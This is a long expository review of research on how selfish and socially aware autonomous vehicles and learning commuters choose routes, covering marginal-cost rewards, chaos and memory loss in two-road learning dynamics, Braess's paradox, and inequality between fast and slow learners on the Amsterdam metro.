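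In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) first tried a version of this reward at the give-way junction. With fixed traffic conditions, selfish AVs averaged 62 to 66 seconds per trip and human drivers 64 to 70, depending on the algorithm. When the AVs also counted the delay they caused, they averaged 57 to 59 seconds and the human drivers 51 to 52.

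That junction is a favourable case, because the route that is best for an AV is also the one on which it delays others least. The extra reward favours the same route as self-interest and only makes the right choice easier to recognise. Psarou and colleagues prove that the reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged when it agrees with self-interest in this way. The two conflict on roads A and B, since A is faster for most drivers but each car causes more delay there.

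In a short test in the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the user equilibrium differs from the system optimum, ten of 111 drivers became AVs and learned for 300 days. Six of the ten had shorter trips with the marginal-cost reward than with the selfish one, but together the ten AVs saved only about 7 seconds out of 1,855, nearly all of it on one vehicle's trip. Total travel time for all 111 vehicles fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, which is less than the variation between runs.

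### Ingolstadt and Provins

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) later tested this reward on a much larger scale in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France, each with four possible routes. The experiments began with 300 days of human driving, after which some of the drivers became AVs and trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE. The AVs then drove for 100 test days without further training.

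Each AV had its origin, destination and departure time, along with an estimate of each route's travel time based on earlier vehicles making the same trip. These estimates must have rested on little data in Provins, where the 523 vehicles travelled between 517 different pairs of places, so almost every vehicle was the only one making its trip. Ingolstadt had 306 pairs, with an average of between three and four vehicles per pair.

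With 40 percent AVs in Ingolstadt, average travel times changed as follows from the human-only period. Positive numbers again mean shorter trips.

| AVs' reward | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| Marginal cost added, weight 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |

Selfish AVs benefited themselves but harmed human drivers, as they did in Csömör. When the AVs counted other people's delay, the harm to human drivers fell by a little over a third, and the average AV trip did not get longer. The researchers found the same pattern in Provins and with other shares of AVs in traffic.

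On a ten-minute trip, selfish AVs would delay a human driver by about ten seconds, and the new reward would reduce that delay by almost four seconds. The evidence that human drivers benefit is fairly good, since their result varied between runs by less than 0.2 percentage points. The AVs gained an average of 0.05 percentage points, or 0.3 seconds on a ten-minute trip, but their result varied between the three runs by about 0.7 points. Psarou and colleagues conclude from this gain that AVs are better off if they act socially, but it is safer to conclude that acting socially to this degree did not slow them on average.

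These AVs clearly outperformed the human drivers they replaced, unlike most AVs in the URB benchmark. They trained for longer and with a different algorithm. The human drivers in the 2026 study also picked their routes at random each day according to the probabilities they had learned, so an AV could gain just by choosing the better route more consistently. The study does not show how much each difference contributed.

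### Why more consideration can backfire

When the researchers raised the weight in Ingolstadt from 0.1 to 0.2, human drivers gained only another 0.1 percentage points. AVs lost 1.3 points and traffic overall lost 0.5, making it slightly worse than with selfish AVs. At a weight of 0.5, both AVs and traffic overall did even worse. In Provins, total travel time increased at a weight of 1.

We should expect some loss for the AVs. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 vehicles on roads A and B are AVs that choose separately, while the other 600 have human drivers who keep to their earlier habits, 402 of them on A. If the AVs learn perfectly, they spread over the two roads until each AV's own time plus β times its marginal cost is the same on both.

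| Weight β | Vehicles on A | AV mean (minutes) | Human mean (minutes) | Mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 755 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 715 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 636 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 597 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 566 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

Selfish AVs crowd road A and delay one another as well as the human drivers. When AVs give a small weight to others' travel times, about 40 of them move to road B. This shortens the trips of the more than 300 AVs that stay on A and lowers the average travel time for AVs. At larger weights, too many AVs take B, the slower road, and their average rises again.

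In this example, however, the average for everyone keeps improving until the weight reaches 1. This should hold more generally if AVs learn well, because an AV with a weight of 1 gains from changing route exactly when the change reduces total travel time. The aim itself therefore does not explain why traffic in Ingolstadt got worse at 0.2.

A more likely cause is that heavier weights make learning harder, although the study does not test this. The marginal cost adds up changes in the trips of 1,034 other vehicles. In a detailed simulation, removing one car can lengthen or shorten many trips by a second or so, for instance because a driver just misses a gap at a junction. If each of the 1,034 trips randomly became one second longer or shorter, the total would typically change by about 32 seconds. A weight of 0.1 adds about 3 seconds of this noise to the AV's reward, and a weight of 0.5 adds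 16, which could easily hide a real difference between two routes. AVs may also settle into a pattern that no single AV can improve but that is still poor for the town. In either case, the best weight has to be found by experiment, and it may differ from town to town.

### When only the most influential AVs care

With 414 AVs and 10,000 training days, the Ingolstadt experiment needs 4.14 million counterfactual simulations. To reduce the computation, the researchers tried giving the marginal-cost reward only to the AVs whose choices matter most and leaving the rest selfish. They identified these AVs by simulating 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes and recording how much the town's total travel time depended on each vehicle's choice.

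When only the most influential 40 percent of AVs took other people's delay into account, human drivers got about two thirds of the benefit they got when all AVs did. The number of extra simulations fell from 4.1 million to about 2.5 million, which includes the 800,000 used to rank the vehicles.

AVs with the marginal-cost reward, which accounts for the delay they cause others, did less well than the selfish AVs. The difference was largest when only the top 10 percent, about 41 vehicles, had this reward. Their trips became 0.18 percent longer than before the AVs arrived, while the selfish AVs' trips became 4.21 percent shorter. An influential AV that avoids delaying others often has to take a slower route itself. The time this saves is spread over a thousand other vehicles, and few others do the same for it. If all AVs have the reward, each sometimes takes a slower route but also benefits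 when the others do.

Caring does not explain all of this gap of 4.4 percentage points, because influential vehicles may have had less to gain from the start. The fleet's average gain was 3.74 percent when all AVs were selfish and 3.78 percent when the top 10 percent cared. The change improved human drivers' results by 0.16 points. If it did the same for the AVs that stayed selfish, their average gain before the change was about 4.05 percent, and that of the influential 10 percent was about 0.95 percent. On this rough estimate, caring lowered the influential AVs' gain by a little over one point, and most of the gap was already there. When the researchers picked 10 percent of the AVs at random instead, those that cared gained 3.45 percent and the others 3.78 percent.

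Even a loss of one percentage point would give a passenger a reason to prefer a selfish AV. A city that wanted only the most influential vehicles to choose routes considerately would probably have to compensate their users.

### Human drivers who stop learning

In the 2026 study, human drivers stop learning on the day the AVs arrive. They keep choosing routes with the same probabilities for the next 10,000 days, however crowded their favourite roads become.

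In the two-road example, freezing human behaviour nearly doubles the harm to human drivers and removes about two thirds of the AVs' gain. When 100 selfish AVs all took road A and human drivers adapted, the AVs' trips fell from 15.2 to 14.3 minutes and the human average rose to 15.4. If the human drivers had kept their old habits, 703 vehicles would have been on A instead of 683, the AVs' trips would have taken 14.9 minutes, and the human average would have been 15.6. In another network the errors could go the other way. The Csömör results suggest that selfish AVs can harm human drivers even when those drivers adapt, since human drivers there were still 0.7 percent slower after 2,000 days of learning alongside selfish AVs.

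Demand is also fixed, with the same vehicles leaving at the same times for the same destinations on every day of training and testing. An AV has four routes and 10,000 days to try them, so it can fit its choices closely to that particular set of vehicles. The experiments do not show whether its policy would still work during a school holiday or a road closure, or after new commuters replaced some of the old ones.

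Since 10,000 days is about 27 years of daily commuting, AVs could not learn this way on real roads. They would have to train in a simulation with an assumed model of human drivers, and the accuracy of that model would limit the quality of their policies. In the Tianjin experiments, a standard model that left out differences in inertia between roads had a 14.5 percent error in average flows in one scenario. The improvement for human drivers in Ingolstadt was 0.6 percentage points of travel time, so a moderate error in the model of human drivers might cancel it.

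Another reason the marginal-cost reward depends on simulation is that nobody can repeat a real morning with one car removed. An operator could estimate the delay each AV causes from traffic counts and a formula, as economists do for road tolls, but that estimate would also depend on a model. *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, a 2026 version of the work on the give-way junction by Psarou, Akman and colleagues, argues that city authorities should help evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose. Cities could contribute records of how their own residents change routes after traffic changes, which the simulations lack.

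## Memory and responsiveness in a two-road learning model

The simulated human drivers on roads A and B had a single learning rate for both reacting and forgetting. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) give reaction and forgetting separate parameters. Their model has no AVs, and all its drivers learn in the same way. It is simple enough that they can prove where traffic ends up instead of simulating it.

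### The map from one day to the next

A continuum of drivers chooses between two roads every day, and x is the fraction on the first road. If the total amount of traffic is N, the trips last

t₁ = (1 − b)Nx

t₂ = bN(1 − x)

The two travel times are equal when x = b, so b is the share of traffic on the first road at user equilibrium. With b = 0.4, each car adds 1.5 times as much delay on the first road as on the second.

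Drivers learn by the multiplicative weights rule, which is common in machine learning. They keep a weight for each road and choose each road with probability proportional to its weight. After each day they find out both travel times and multiply each road's weight by (1 − ε)^t, where t is that road's travel time and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, a travel time of 5 leaves a road with 59 percent of its previous weight.

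The memory loss s determines how quickly drivers forget past travel times. Before each daily update, drivers raise the old weights to the power 1 − s, which brings the weights closer together. If s = 0, every past day counts equally, and if s = 1, only yesterday counts. With s = 0.25, a travel time from three days before yesterday has 42 percent of the influence of yesterday's.

Together, these rules give the next day's share on the first road:

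x_next = x^(1−s) / [x^(1−s) + (1 − x)^(1−s) exp(a(x − b))]

The remaining symbol, a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), is the intensity of choice of the whole population. It is the traffic volume N multiplied by each driver's intensity of choice, ln(1/(1 − ε)), which measures how strongly a driver shifts towards the road that has looked faster.

The map is easier to follow in terms of the log-odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is zero when the traffic is evenly split:

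L_next = (1 − s)L − a(x − b)

Each day, drivers lose a fraction s of their existing preference and then shift their preference away from the overcrowded road. This rule is a simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, a model that behavioural economists fit to people's choices in laboratory games.

### When traffic settles

Traffic can rest only where x_next = x. Apart from the two extremes, in which everyone is on one road, there is exactly one such point:

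x = b + (s/a) ln((1 − x)/x)

With full memory, the logarithm drops out and the resting point is the user equilibrium. With any memory loss, the resting point lies between b and an even split.

To find out whether traffic returns to this point after a small disturbance, one differentiates the map there. A small change in x changes L by 1/(x(1 − x)) times as much, so the slope of the map at the resting point is

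1 − s − a·x(1 − x)

If the slope lies between −1 and 1, disturbances shrink from day to day. It is always below 1, so the condition for stability is

a·x(1 − x) < 2 − s

For b = 0.4 and full memory, this condition becomes 0.24a < 2, so traffic stops settling when a passes about 8.3. Bielawski and colleagues also prove that if the resting point is stable, traffic reaches it from any starting split except those with everyone on one road.

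By the same derivation, the 755-to-245 split between roads A and B is stable with full memory only if one extra minute of travel time on a road lowers drivers' odds of choosing it by less than about 23 percent.

It also explains why the drivers simulated by Jamróz and colleagues settled down. Those drivers averaged past travel times with a learning rate of 0.2 and chose with a spread of 5 minutes. This corresponds to the map with s = 0.2 and an individual intensity of 0.2/5 = 0.04 per minute, but only roughly, because the simulated drivers learned only about the road they had taken. The left side of the stability condition is then about 0.4, far below the limit of 1.8. If the same drivers had relied only on yesterday's times, the left side would have been about 1.9 and the limit 1, so traffic would never have settled.

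### Overshooting

At a = 35, with b = 0.4 and full memory, the resting point is far past the stability limit. Suppose 20 percent of drivers take the first road, so L = −1.39. This is 20 points below the road's equilibrium share, so L rises by 35 × 0.2 = 7, to 5.61. The next day 99.6 percent of drivers take the first road, almost 60 points too many. L falls by 20.9, to −15.3, and almost nobody takes the road the following day. Its share is then 40 points below equilibrium, so L rises by 14, to −1.26, and the share returns to 22 percent.

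The table continues this example and repeats it for two levels of memory loss. The entries are percentages of drivers on the first road.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 20 | 99.6 | 0 | 22 | 99.3 | 0 | 15 | 99.9 | 0 | 54 |
| s = 0.25 | 20 | 99.7 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 99.7 |
| s = 0.5 | 20 | 99.8 | 0 | 99.4 | 0 | 99.2 | 0 | 99.2 | 0 | 99.2 |

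With full memory, traffic seems at first to repeat every three days, but the pattern has broken down by day 9. Starting with 21 percent of drivers on the first road instead of 20 percent changes that road's share on day 9 from 54 percent to 19 percent. With s = 0.5, traffic soon alternates between two nearly fixed states.

The potential function still has its minimum at the user equilibrium, but traffic overshoots it and ends up on the other side.

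### What forgetting changes

If a stays the same, forgetting moves the resting point away from user equilibrium and makes traffic unstable at a lower intensity of choice. The next table shows both effects for b = 0.4.

| Memory loss s | Resting share at a = 4 | Traffic stops settling at a ≈ | Behaviour at very large a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8.3 | Chaos |
| 0.25 | 42% | 7.2 | Chaos |
| 0.5 | 43% | 6.1 | Two-day cycle |
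| 1 | 45% | 4.0 | Two-day cycle |

Forgetting also means that even very unequal roads cannot keep traffic stable if drivers are responsive enough. With full memory, the limit is a = 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 22 for b = 0.1 and 102 for b = 0.02, so some pair of roads would keep traffic stable however responsive drivers are. With s = 0.5, no pair of roads does so once a exceeds about 37.

The advantage of forgetting appears after stability is lost. Bielawski and colleagues prove that, for large enough a, nearly every starting point leads to a two-day cycle if

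(1 − s)/(2 − s) < b < 1/(2 − s)

and that the system is chaotic if b lies outside this interval. For s = 0.25, the interval runs from 0.429 to 0.571, which excludes 0.4. For s = 0.5, it runs from 0.333 to 0.667, which includes it. With full memory it shrinks to the single point 0.5.

The lower end of the interval comes from comparing a crowded day with an empty one. When everyone takes the first road, its log-odds fall by a(1 − b), and when nobody takes it, they rise by ab. At a = 35, the fall is 21 and the rise is 14. With full memory, the rise after one empty day is too small to offset the fall after one fully crowded day, so regular alternation is impossible. With s = 0.5, drivers forget half of the fall before the next update, and the rise of 14 exceeds the remaining 10.5. With s = 0.25, 15.75 remains, so the rise is too small. The general condition is b > (1 − s)(1 − b), which rearranges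 to the lower limit. The upper limit follows in the same way for the second road.

In the example with s = 0.5, the average trip in the predictable cycle takes about 2.1 times as long as at user equilibrium, compared with about 1.8 times in the irregular traffic with full memory. The cycle's only benefit is that a commuter or traffic manager could know in advance which road will be jammed.

### What chaos means here

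Bielawski and colleagues use a definition of chaos that goes back to a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close infinitely often, but also move more than some fixed distance apart infinitely often. The map contains no randomness, so the irregularity comes entirely from the drivers' reactions.

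The researchers prove chaos by showing that, when a is large, some split repeats exactly every three days. For a continuous map of this kind, a three-day cycle implies cycles of every length and Li-Yorke chaos. It also implies that the number of distinguishable traffic histories grows in the long run by a factor of at least about 1.62 per day, which compounds to a factor of almost two million over 30 days.

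At some values of a, a map can meet the definition of chaos even though nearly all starting points lead to a regular cycle, perhaps a long one. The theorem therefore rules out a simple description of all possible traffic, but a city with a chaotic map could still have fairly regular jams.

### More traffic alone can destabilise learning

The work on memory loss extends *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019), which studied drivers who forget nothing. Because a includes the traffic volume, a city's traffic can become unstable without any change in how drivers learn. If b = 0.4 and a = 6, traffic settles at user equilibrium. If the number of drivers then grows by 40 percent, a rises to 8.4 and traffic no longer settles there. Drivers react to the difference in travel time between the two roads, and the same percentage imbalance in traffic now produces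 a larger difference.

Chotibut and colleagues call the critical volume the system's carrying capacity. Above it, two equally good roads produce a two-day cycle, and two unequal roads eventually produce chaos as traffic grows. The researchers extend their results to more than two roads, to polynomial travel times and to games with many individual cars.

Although daily traffic never settles, its average over time does. With full memory, the log-odds after T days are

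L_T = L_0 − a Σ(x_d − b)

where the sum runs over the days so far. The log-odds stay within fixed bounds, so the sum does too, and the average of x_d must approach b. Over days 0 to 8 of the example with full memory, an average of 39.5 percent of drivers took the first road, very close to the equilibrium share of 40 percent. This property fails when drivers forget. In the cycle with s = 0.5, the average is 49.6 percent.

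The averages hide the cost to drivers. The mean trip on a given day takes

N[b(1 − b) + (x − b)²]

so every departure from equilibrium lengthens it. In the full-memory example, each road's average travel time over the nine days is close to the equilibrium value, but the average driver's trip takes 78 percent longer. Most drivers are on a road on exactly the days when it is jammed. With two equal roads and very heavy traffic, almost everyone changes road together each day, and the average trip takes nearly twice as long as at equilibrium. At equilibrium the price of anarchy in this game is 1, so selfish drivers would lose nothing if they could only get there.

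Drivers' regret also stays above zero. Averaged over time, it equals N times the mean of (x − b)², because taking either road every day would have taken only that road's average time. Multiplicative weights has no regret if ε shrinks suitably, but this guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For roads A and B, where the worst possible trip takes 38 minutes, the bound that Chotibut and colleagues quote takes nearly 1,100 days to fall below one minute a day.

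They add that growing traffic can cancel the effect of a shrinking ε. If ε falls as 1/√n, where n is the day, and traffic grows in proportion to √n, then a stays in the chaotic range permanently. This is correct but has limited practical importance, since traffic would have to grow tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000, about 27 years later. Their other objection, that people whose ε kept shrinking would eventually hardly learn at all, is more convincing.

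Learning rules other than multiplicative weights can also be unstable. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) study a broad family of rules in which drivers minimise their total past travel time plus a penalty that discourages extreme splits. Multiplicative weights is the rule produced by one such penalty. For every penalty in the family, enough traffic on two unequal roads leads to chaos, but the average split still equals the user equilibrium.

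With one unusual penalty, at b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, traffic returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance but can become chaotic from other starting points. So a planner who saw traffic recover from a minor accident could not conclude that it would also recover from a bridge closure.

### Learners who do reach user equilibrium

Drivers in the cumulative logit model of Li and colleagues, who do reach user equilibrium, follow nearly the same rule. They multiply each day's travel time by a weight η, add it to a running total, and apply the logit rule with a sensitivity r. For two roads and a constant η, this is exactly the full-memory map with an individual intensity of choice of rη.

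The model explains why, at user equilibrium, 40 percent of drivers choose the first road and 60 percent the second, even though both take equally long. A driver who compares average travel times would eventually see no difference between the roads. The cumulative model keeps the differences from earlier days in its totals, so drivers still prefer the second road after the daily times have become equal. If one road is always slower, the difference in totals grows until nobody uses that road.

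Li and colleagues prove convergence if η shrinks to zero slowly enough that the sum of all the weights is infinite, or if η is constant and less than 1/(2rK), where K measures how steeply travel times rise with traffic. For the two-road game with b = 0.4, the second condition requires a to be below about 0.83. This is sufficient but far from necessary, because the full-memory map is stable up to a = 8.3.

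The two groups' theorems are therefore compatible. In one of Li and colleagues' numerical tests, on a four-link network with η held at 1, drivers came very close to equilibrium in under 30 days when r was 1 but failed to converge when r was 2.5. When η shrank as 1/(t + 1), where t is the day, they converged even with r = 40.

### Which assumptions separate the results

In both models, everyone revises their choice once a day, knowing yesterday's travel times on both roads. The optimistic result requires reactions that are weak from the start or fade over time, whereas the chaos theorems hold the reaction fixed and let traffic grow.

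Exact convergence to user equilibrium also requires perfect memory. Li and colleagues show that drivers who average past travel times can reach it too, if their sensitivity grows in exact proportion to the number of days. But when the researchers changed one or both of the exponents in this scheme by 0.01, simulated traffic was still well short of the required precision after 100,000 days.

*Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the study of forgetting, cites laboratory estimates from other games. In those experiments, large intensities of choice are common, and memory loss is reliably above zero but varies widely from game to game. If commuters resemble these participants, their resting point is only near the user equilibrium, and it may not be stable. However, the intensity of choice depends on the units of payoff,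 so a large value in another game is little evidence of a large value when payoffs are minutes of travel time.

The Tianjin experiments allow a more direct check. In the scenario with 11 people on the larger road at equilibrium, suppose 13 people took that road yesterday and 3 took the smaller one, which made the larger road 20 minutes slower. At the observed switching rates, 27 percent of the 13 leave the larger road and 29 percent of the 3 join it, which puts 10.4 people there today. If only 9 had taken it yesterday, the same calculation would give 11.3.

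The students thus overshot the equilibrium, but by much less than the previous day's error. The implied slope is between about −0.1 and −0.3, well inside the stable range. If the students followed the map with a slope of −0.2, traffic would have to grow by at least two thirds before it stopped settling. The estimate is rough because it comes from average switching rates in small groups, but it suggests that the students' fluctuations were random rather than chaotic.

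The form of the rule matters as well as the strength of the reaction. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three rules that become identical when drivers adjust continuously in tiny steps. In that limit, all three converge in the simple congestion games they study. With larger steps, they behave differently:

- If each road's share grows in proportion to 1 plus a multiple of its payoff, traffic converges however large the step is.
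- If drivers compare themselves with a randomly chosen driver and copy that person's choice with a probability proportional to the gain, the outcome can be stable, unstable or chaotic, depending on the equilibrium split and the step size.
- If shares grow exponentially with payoff, as in multiplicative weights, large enough steps always destabilise the equilibrium, and they produce chaos unless the two roads are equally good.

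The first rule is safer because, however large the step, the odds between two roads cannot change in one day by a factor greater than the ratio of their payoffs. An exponential rule has no such limit. All three rules describe people who learn from experience, so evidence that people learn this way is not enough to predict whether traffic will settle.

### What this implies for fast-reacting AVs

The parameter a measures how far the whole population moves in response to one day's travel times. An AV that chooses a route in a millisecond can still have a low intensity of choice, so computing speed alone does not imply that AVs will make traffic chaotic. If AVs revised their routes many times a day in small steps, using current data, they would come closer to the continuous limit, in which all three rules converge.

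The danger would come from many cars that run similar software, receive the same slightly outdated travel times and all move to whichever road looked faster. These cars would raise the population's average responsiveness, but the model's drivers are identical, so it gives no estimate of how many such cars would cause the danger. Bielawski and colleagues leave mixed populations of learners with memory loss to future work. The model also does not cover a centrally routed fleet, because the fleet's operator can split the cars between the roads.

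Manufacturers can choose these parameters for autonomous cars, but not for human commuters. Li and colleagues' conditions suggest using weak or gradually fading reactions. Longer memory is less clearly an improvement. It brings the resting point closer to user equilibrium and raises the stability limit, but it can turn a two-day cycle into chaos if drivers' reactions still exceed that limit. Fading reactions also make drivers slower to adapt when conditions change, which is why some learning algorithms are designed to forget old data.

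The drivers in the model never notice a pattern, even if the same road is jammed every other day for years. An AV that detected the two-day cycle could stay on the road that was crowded yesterday and find it almost empty. Like the contrary responders in the commuting experiments, it would keep this advantage only while such AVs were few.

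## Groups of commuters who learn at different speeds

The two-road learning model assumes that all drivers react equally strongly and forget equally fast, but real commuters differ. Someone with flexible hours may try a new road in its first week, while someone who would lose pay for being late may keep to the old one for months. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulate two groups that learn at different speeds to study who gains when a city extends its network. The simulations include no AVs. The learning rate represents income, spare time and access to information.

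### How a new link can slow everyone down

Braess's paradox is named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Suppose 200 commuters travel from a suburb to the city centre by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 1 unit of time, and a narrow road, which takes x/200 units if x commuters use it. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and second on the lower one. At the user equilibrium, 100 commuters take each route and each trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 units, for a total travel time of 300 units.

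The city then connects the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to cross. Commuters can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first person to do so needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, so the others have reason to follow. Once all 200 use the link, each trip takes 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 400. Nobody gains by going back, because the old routes now take 2 as well. The system optimum is still 300, since everyone could ignore the link. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, the upper limit for linear travel times.

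Michailidis and colleagues report the same totals, 300 before the link opens and 400 after, for a version in which two groups of 100 commuters start from different places. The travel-time formulas printed in their paper would give 400 in both cases, so the totals seem to come from Braess's usual formulas. They also cite reports of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

### Measuring the cost of learning

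Some commuters discover a new link sooner than others. Suppose 100 of the 200 learn quickly and all start using it, while the other 100 still divide evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 150 people and takes 0.75. The fast learners' trips still take 1.5, as they did before the link opened, but the slow learners' trips now take 1.75 instead of 1.5, even though they haven't changed their routes.

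Michailidis and colleagues use two measures to describe such a situation:

price of learning at step t = expected total travel time at step t / total travel time at the system optimum

source disparity = mean travel time from origin 1 − mean travel time from origin 2

If the fast learners live at origin 1, the price of learning is 325/300, or about 1.08, and the source disparity is −0.25. If half of each group uses the link instead, the narrow roads still carry 150 people each and the total is still 325, but both groups average 1.625 and the disparity is zero. The price of learning is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether one group is worse off than the other.

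The name "price of learning" is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes the inefficiency caused by selfish route choice. In the Braess network, a value between 1 and 1.33 means that learners do better than perfectly informed selfish commuters would.

### Fast and slow learners on the Braess network

Each simulated commuter learns by Q-learning, which the AVs in Csömör also used. After a trip, the commuter updates the estimate Q for the route just taken:

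new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q − old Q)

The reward is minus the travel time, and α is the learning rate. The γ term gives some weight to future trips, but it does not favour any route in the long run, because today's choice does not affect which routes are open tomorrow. Commuters try a random route less often over time.

The simulations have 200 commuters, 100 from each origin, and last 10,000 steps. The researchers repeated each one 40 times with different random starting estimates. When the groups had different learning rates, the average stayed at 0.2 and the ratio went up to 5 to 1 in either direction. At 5 to 1, the rates are 0.33 and 0.067, so a fast learner's old estimate loses half its weight after about two more trips on the same route, and a slow learner's after about ten.

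When both groups learned at the same rate, total travel time on the Braess network ended up between the system optimum and the equilibrium, and the disparity between the groups fluctuated around zero. When the rates differed, the price of learning was similar, but the faster learners had shorter trips throughout, including at the end. The disparity appeared after the new link opened and was largest when the learning rates differed most.

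The advantage lasts even though slow learners have 10,000 steps to catch up, and fading exploration may be the reason. Commuters who rarely try other routes keep their last estimates of those routes, and slow learners' estimates are further out of date when exploration fades. The simulations do not test this explanation.

The link to income is also indirect. Michailidis and colleagues cite research in which residents of low-income neighbourhoods explored less of their city and people with more resources tolerated more risk. But their simulated commuters all explore equally often and differ only in how much they learn from each trip. An experiment that varied exploration would match this research more closely.

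### Passengers on the Amsterdam metro

The second network is a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro, so its commuters are rail passengers, not drivers. They travel to Central station from Sloterdijk in the west (West in the model) or Bijlmer Arena in the southeast (East). The cost of a link is its timetabled travel time multiplied by 1 + x/K, where x is the number of passengers and K is the link's capacity, so a link at capacity has twice the cost of an empty one. A full train takes about as long as an empty one, so much of this extra cost must represent the discomfort of crowding.

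The researchers compare the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the network with that line, and a possible future network with a direct line from West to Amstel station. The table gives the equilibrium costs, with the averages for each origin calculated from the published totals and disparities.

| Network | Total cost | Mean from West | Mean from East | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
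| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 43.6 | 29.9 | 13.8 |
| With the West–Amstel line added | 6,648 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 4.5 |

Each extension lowers the total and narrows the gap. The last extension leaves passengers from East slightly worse off, because some passengers from West move onto the Amstel–Central link that East passengers use. The price of anarchy is 1 in all three networks, so any price of learning above 1 here is due entirely to learning.

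When all passengers learned at the same rate, costs eventually fell to the equilibrium level, though the disparity kept oscillating with the North–South line. With unequal rates, the first two networks still reached a price of learning of 1, but this took thousands of steps at ratios such as 5 to 1. If a step is one day's commute, a thousand steps is about four working years, and many passengers would change jobs or move house before the network became efficient.

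With the North–South line, when East passengers learned faster, West passengers had longer trips than at either the equilibrium or the optimum, even though the price of learning reached 1. This is possible because a small shift in routes near the optimum barely changes total travel time but can still lengthen one group's trips and shorten the other's.

On the West–Amstel line, however, the price of learning levelled off above 1 for some ratios, so passengers never reached the equilibrium. In several cases, the faster-learning group also kept an advantage it would not have at equilibrium.

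Before the North–South line was added, West passengers had only one route, so their learning rate could not affect the results. Any effect of the ratio in that network must come from the East group's rate, which changes with the ratio because the average is fixed. The other networks have a milder form of the same problem, since the experiments never change one group's rate while holding the other's constant.

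Michailidis and colleagues suggest that cities could help slower learners with targeted communication, with real-time travel information or by opening new lines gradually. They do not simulate these measures. Real-time information would probably do more than raise passengers' learning rate, because they would no longer have to try a route to find out how long it takes.

### Whether diversity steadies traffic

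Unequal learning speeds may be unfair, but one might hope that they at least prevent everyone from changing roads at once. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, extend the two-road model without memory loss to drivers of many types. A fraction μ_i of drivers belongs to type i, and a fraction x_i of that type takes the first road. The log-odds L_i of each type change as follows:

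L_i,next = L_i − a_i(X − b)

Here X = Σ μ_i x_i is the share of all traffic on the first road, and b is its share at user equilibrium. Types can differ in their starting habits and in a_i, their intensity of choice. (The paper calls a_i a learning rate, but it is not the same thing as α in Q-learning.)

Every driver observes the same excess X − b. If S is the sum of X − b over all past days, a type's log-odds are their starting value minus a_i S. S therefore determines the behaviour of the whole population, even if it has hundreds of types, so the researchers can study the system as a one-dimensional map.

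They prove that if the two roads are not equally good (b ≠ ½) and every type has a high enough intensity, traffic is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. Diversity does not prevent this, because a large a_i makes starting habits unimportant. Nearly everyone avoids the first road when S is clearly positive and takes it when S is clearly negative. In one example with 999 types, whose intensities range from 6 to 42, traffic still fluctuates erratically after 20,000 rounds.

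The theorem does not cover a city where some drivers always react slowly, but chaos can still occur there. If some people never change roads, the others play a smaller game of the same kind on the remaining space.

At the other extreme, the preprint of the paper gives an explicit guarantee: Bielawski and colleagues prove that traffic converges to equilibrium if every type's intensity is below 8. Between these cases, the derivative that Bielawski and colleagues calculate in their proofs gives a condition for traffic to return to equilibrium after a small disturbance:

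Σ μ_i a_i x_i(1 − x_i) < 2

With a single type, this is the stability condition for drivers with full memory. With several types, stability depends on the average, so slow drivers can stabilize a mixture that includes fast ones. In an illustrative case with b = 0.4, human drivers have an intensity of 4 and AVs have an intensity of 35. The AVs would never settle on their own. If both groups put 40 percent of their traffic on the first road at equilibrium, the mixture is stable as long as fewer than about 14 percent of vehicles are AVs. If everyone instead starts by choosing each road with equal probability, the limit is about 22 percent, because the AVs then move further towards the second road and fewer of them are undecided.

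Differences in habit can also help traffic settle. Suppose everyone has an intensity of 9. If all drivers take the first road with probability 40 percent, the left side of the condition is 2.16 and traffic does not settle. If half of them take it with probability 20 percent and half with probability 60 percent, the total flow is the same, but the left side falls to 1.8 and traffic settles.

Diversity can also make a population less stable. Another of the paper's examples has two equal groups, one three times as responsive as the other, with b = 0.3 and starting shares of 20 and 60 percent. By the same condition, this population becomes unstable when its average intensity passes about 9.1, compared with 9.5 for a uniform population. The threshold is lower because the more responsive group is also more evenly divided between the roads, so more of its members change roads when travel times change.

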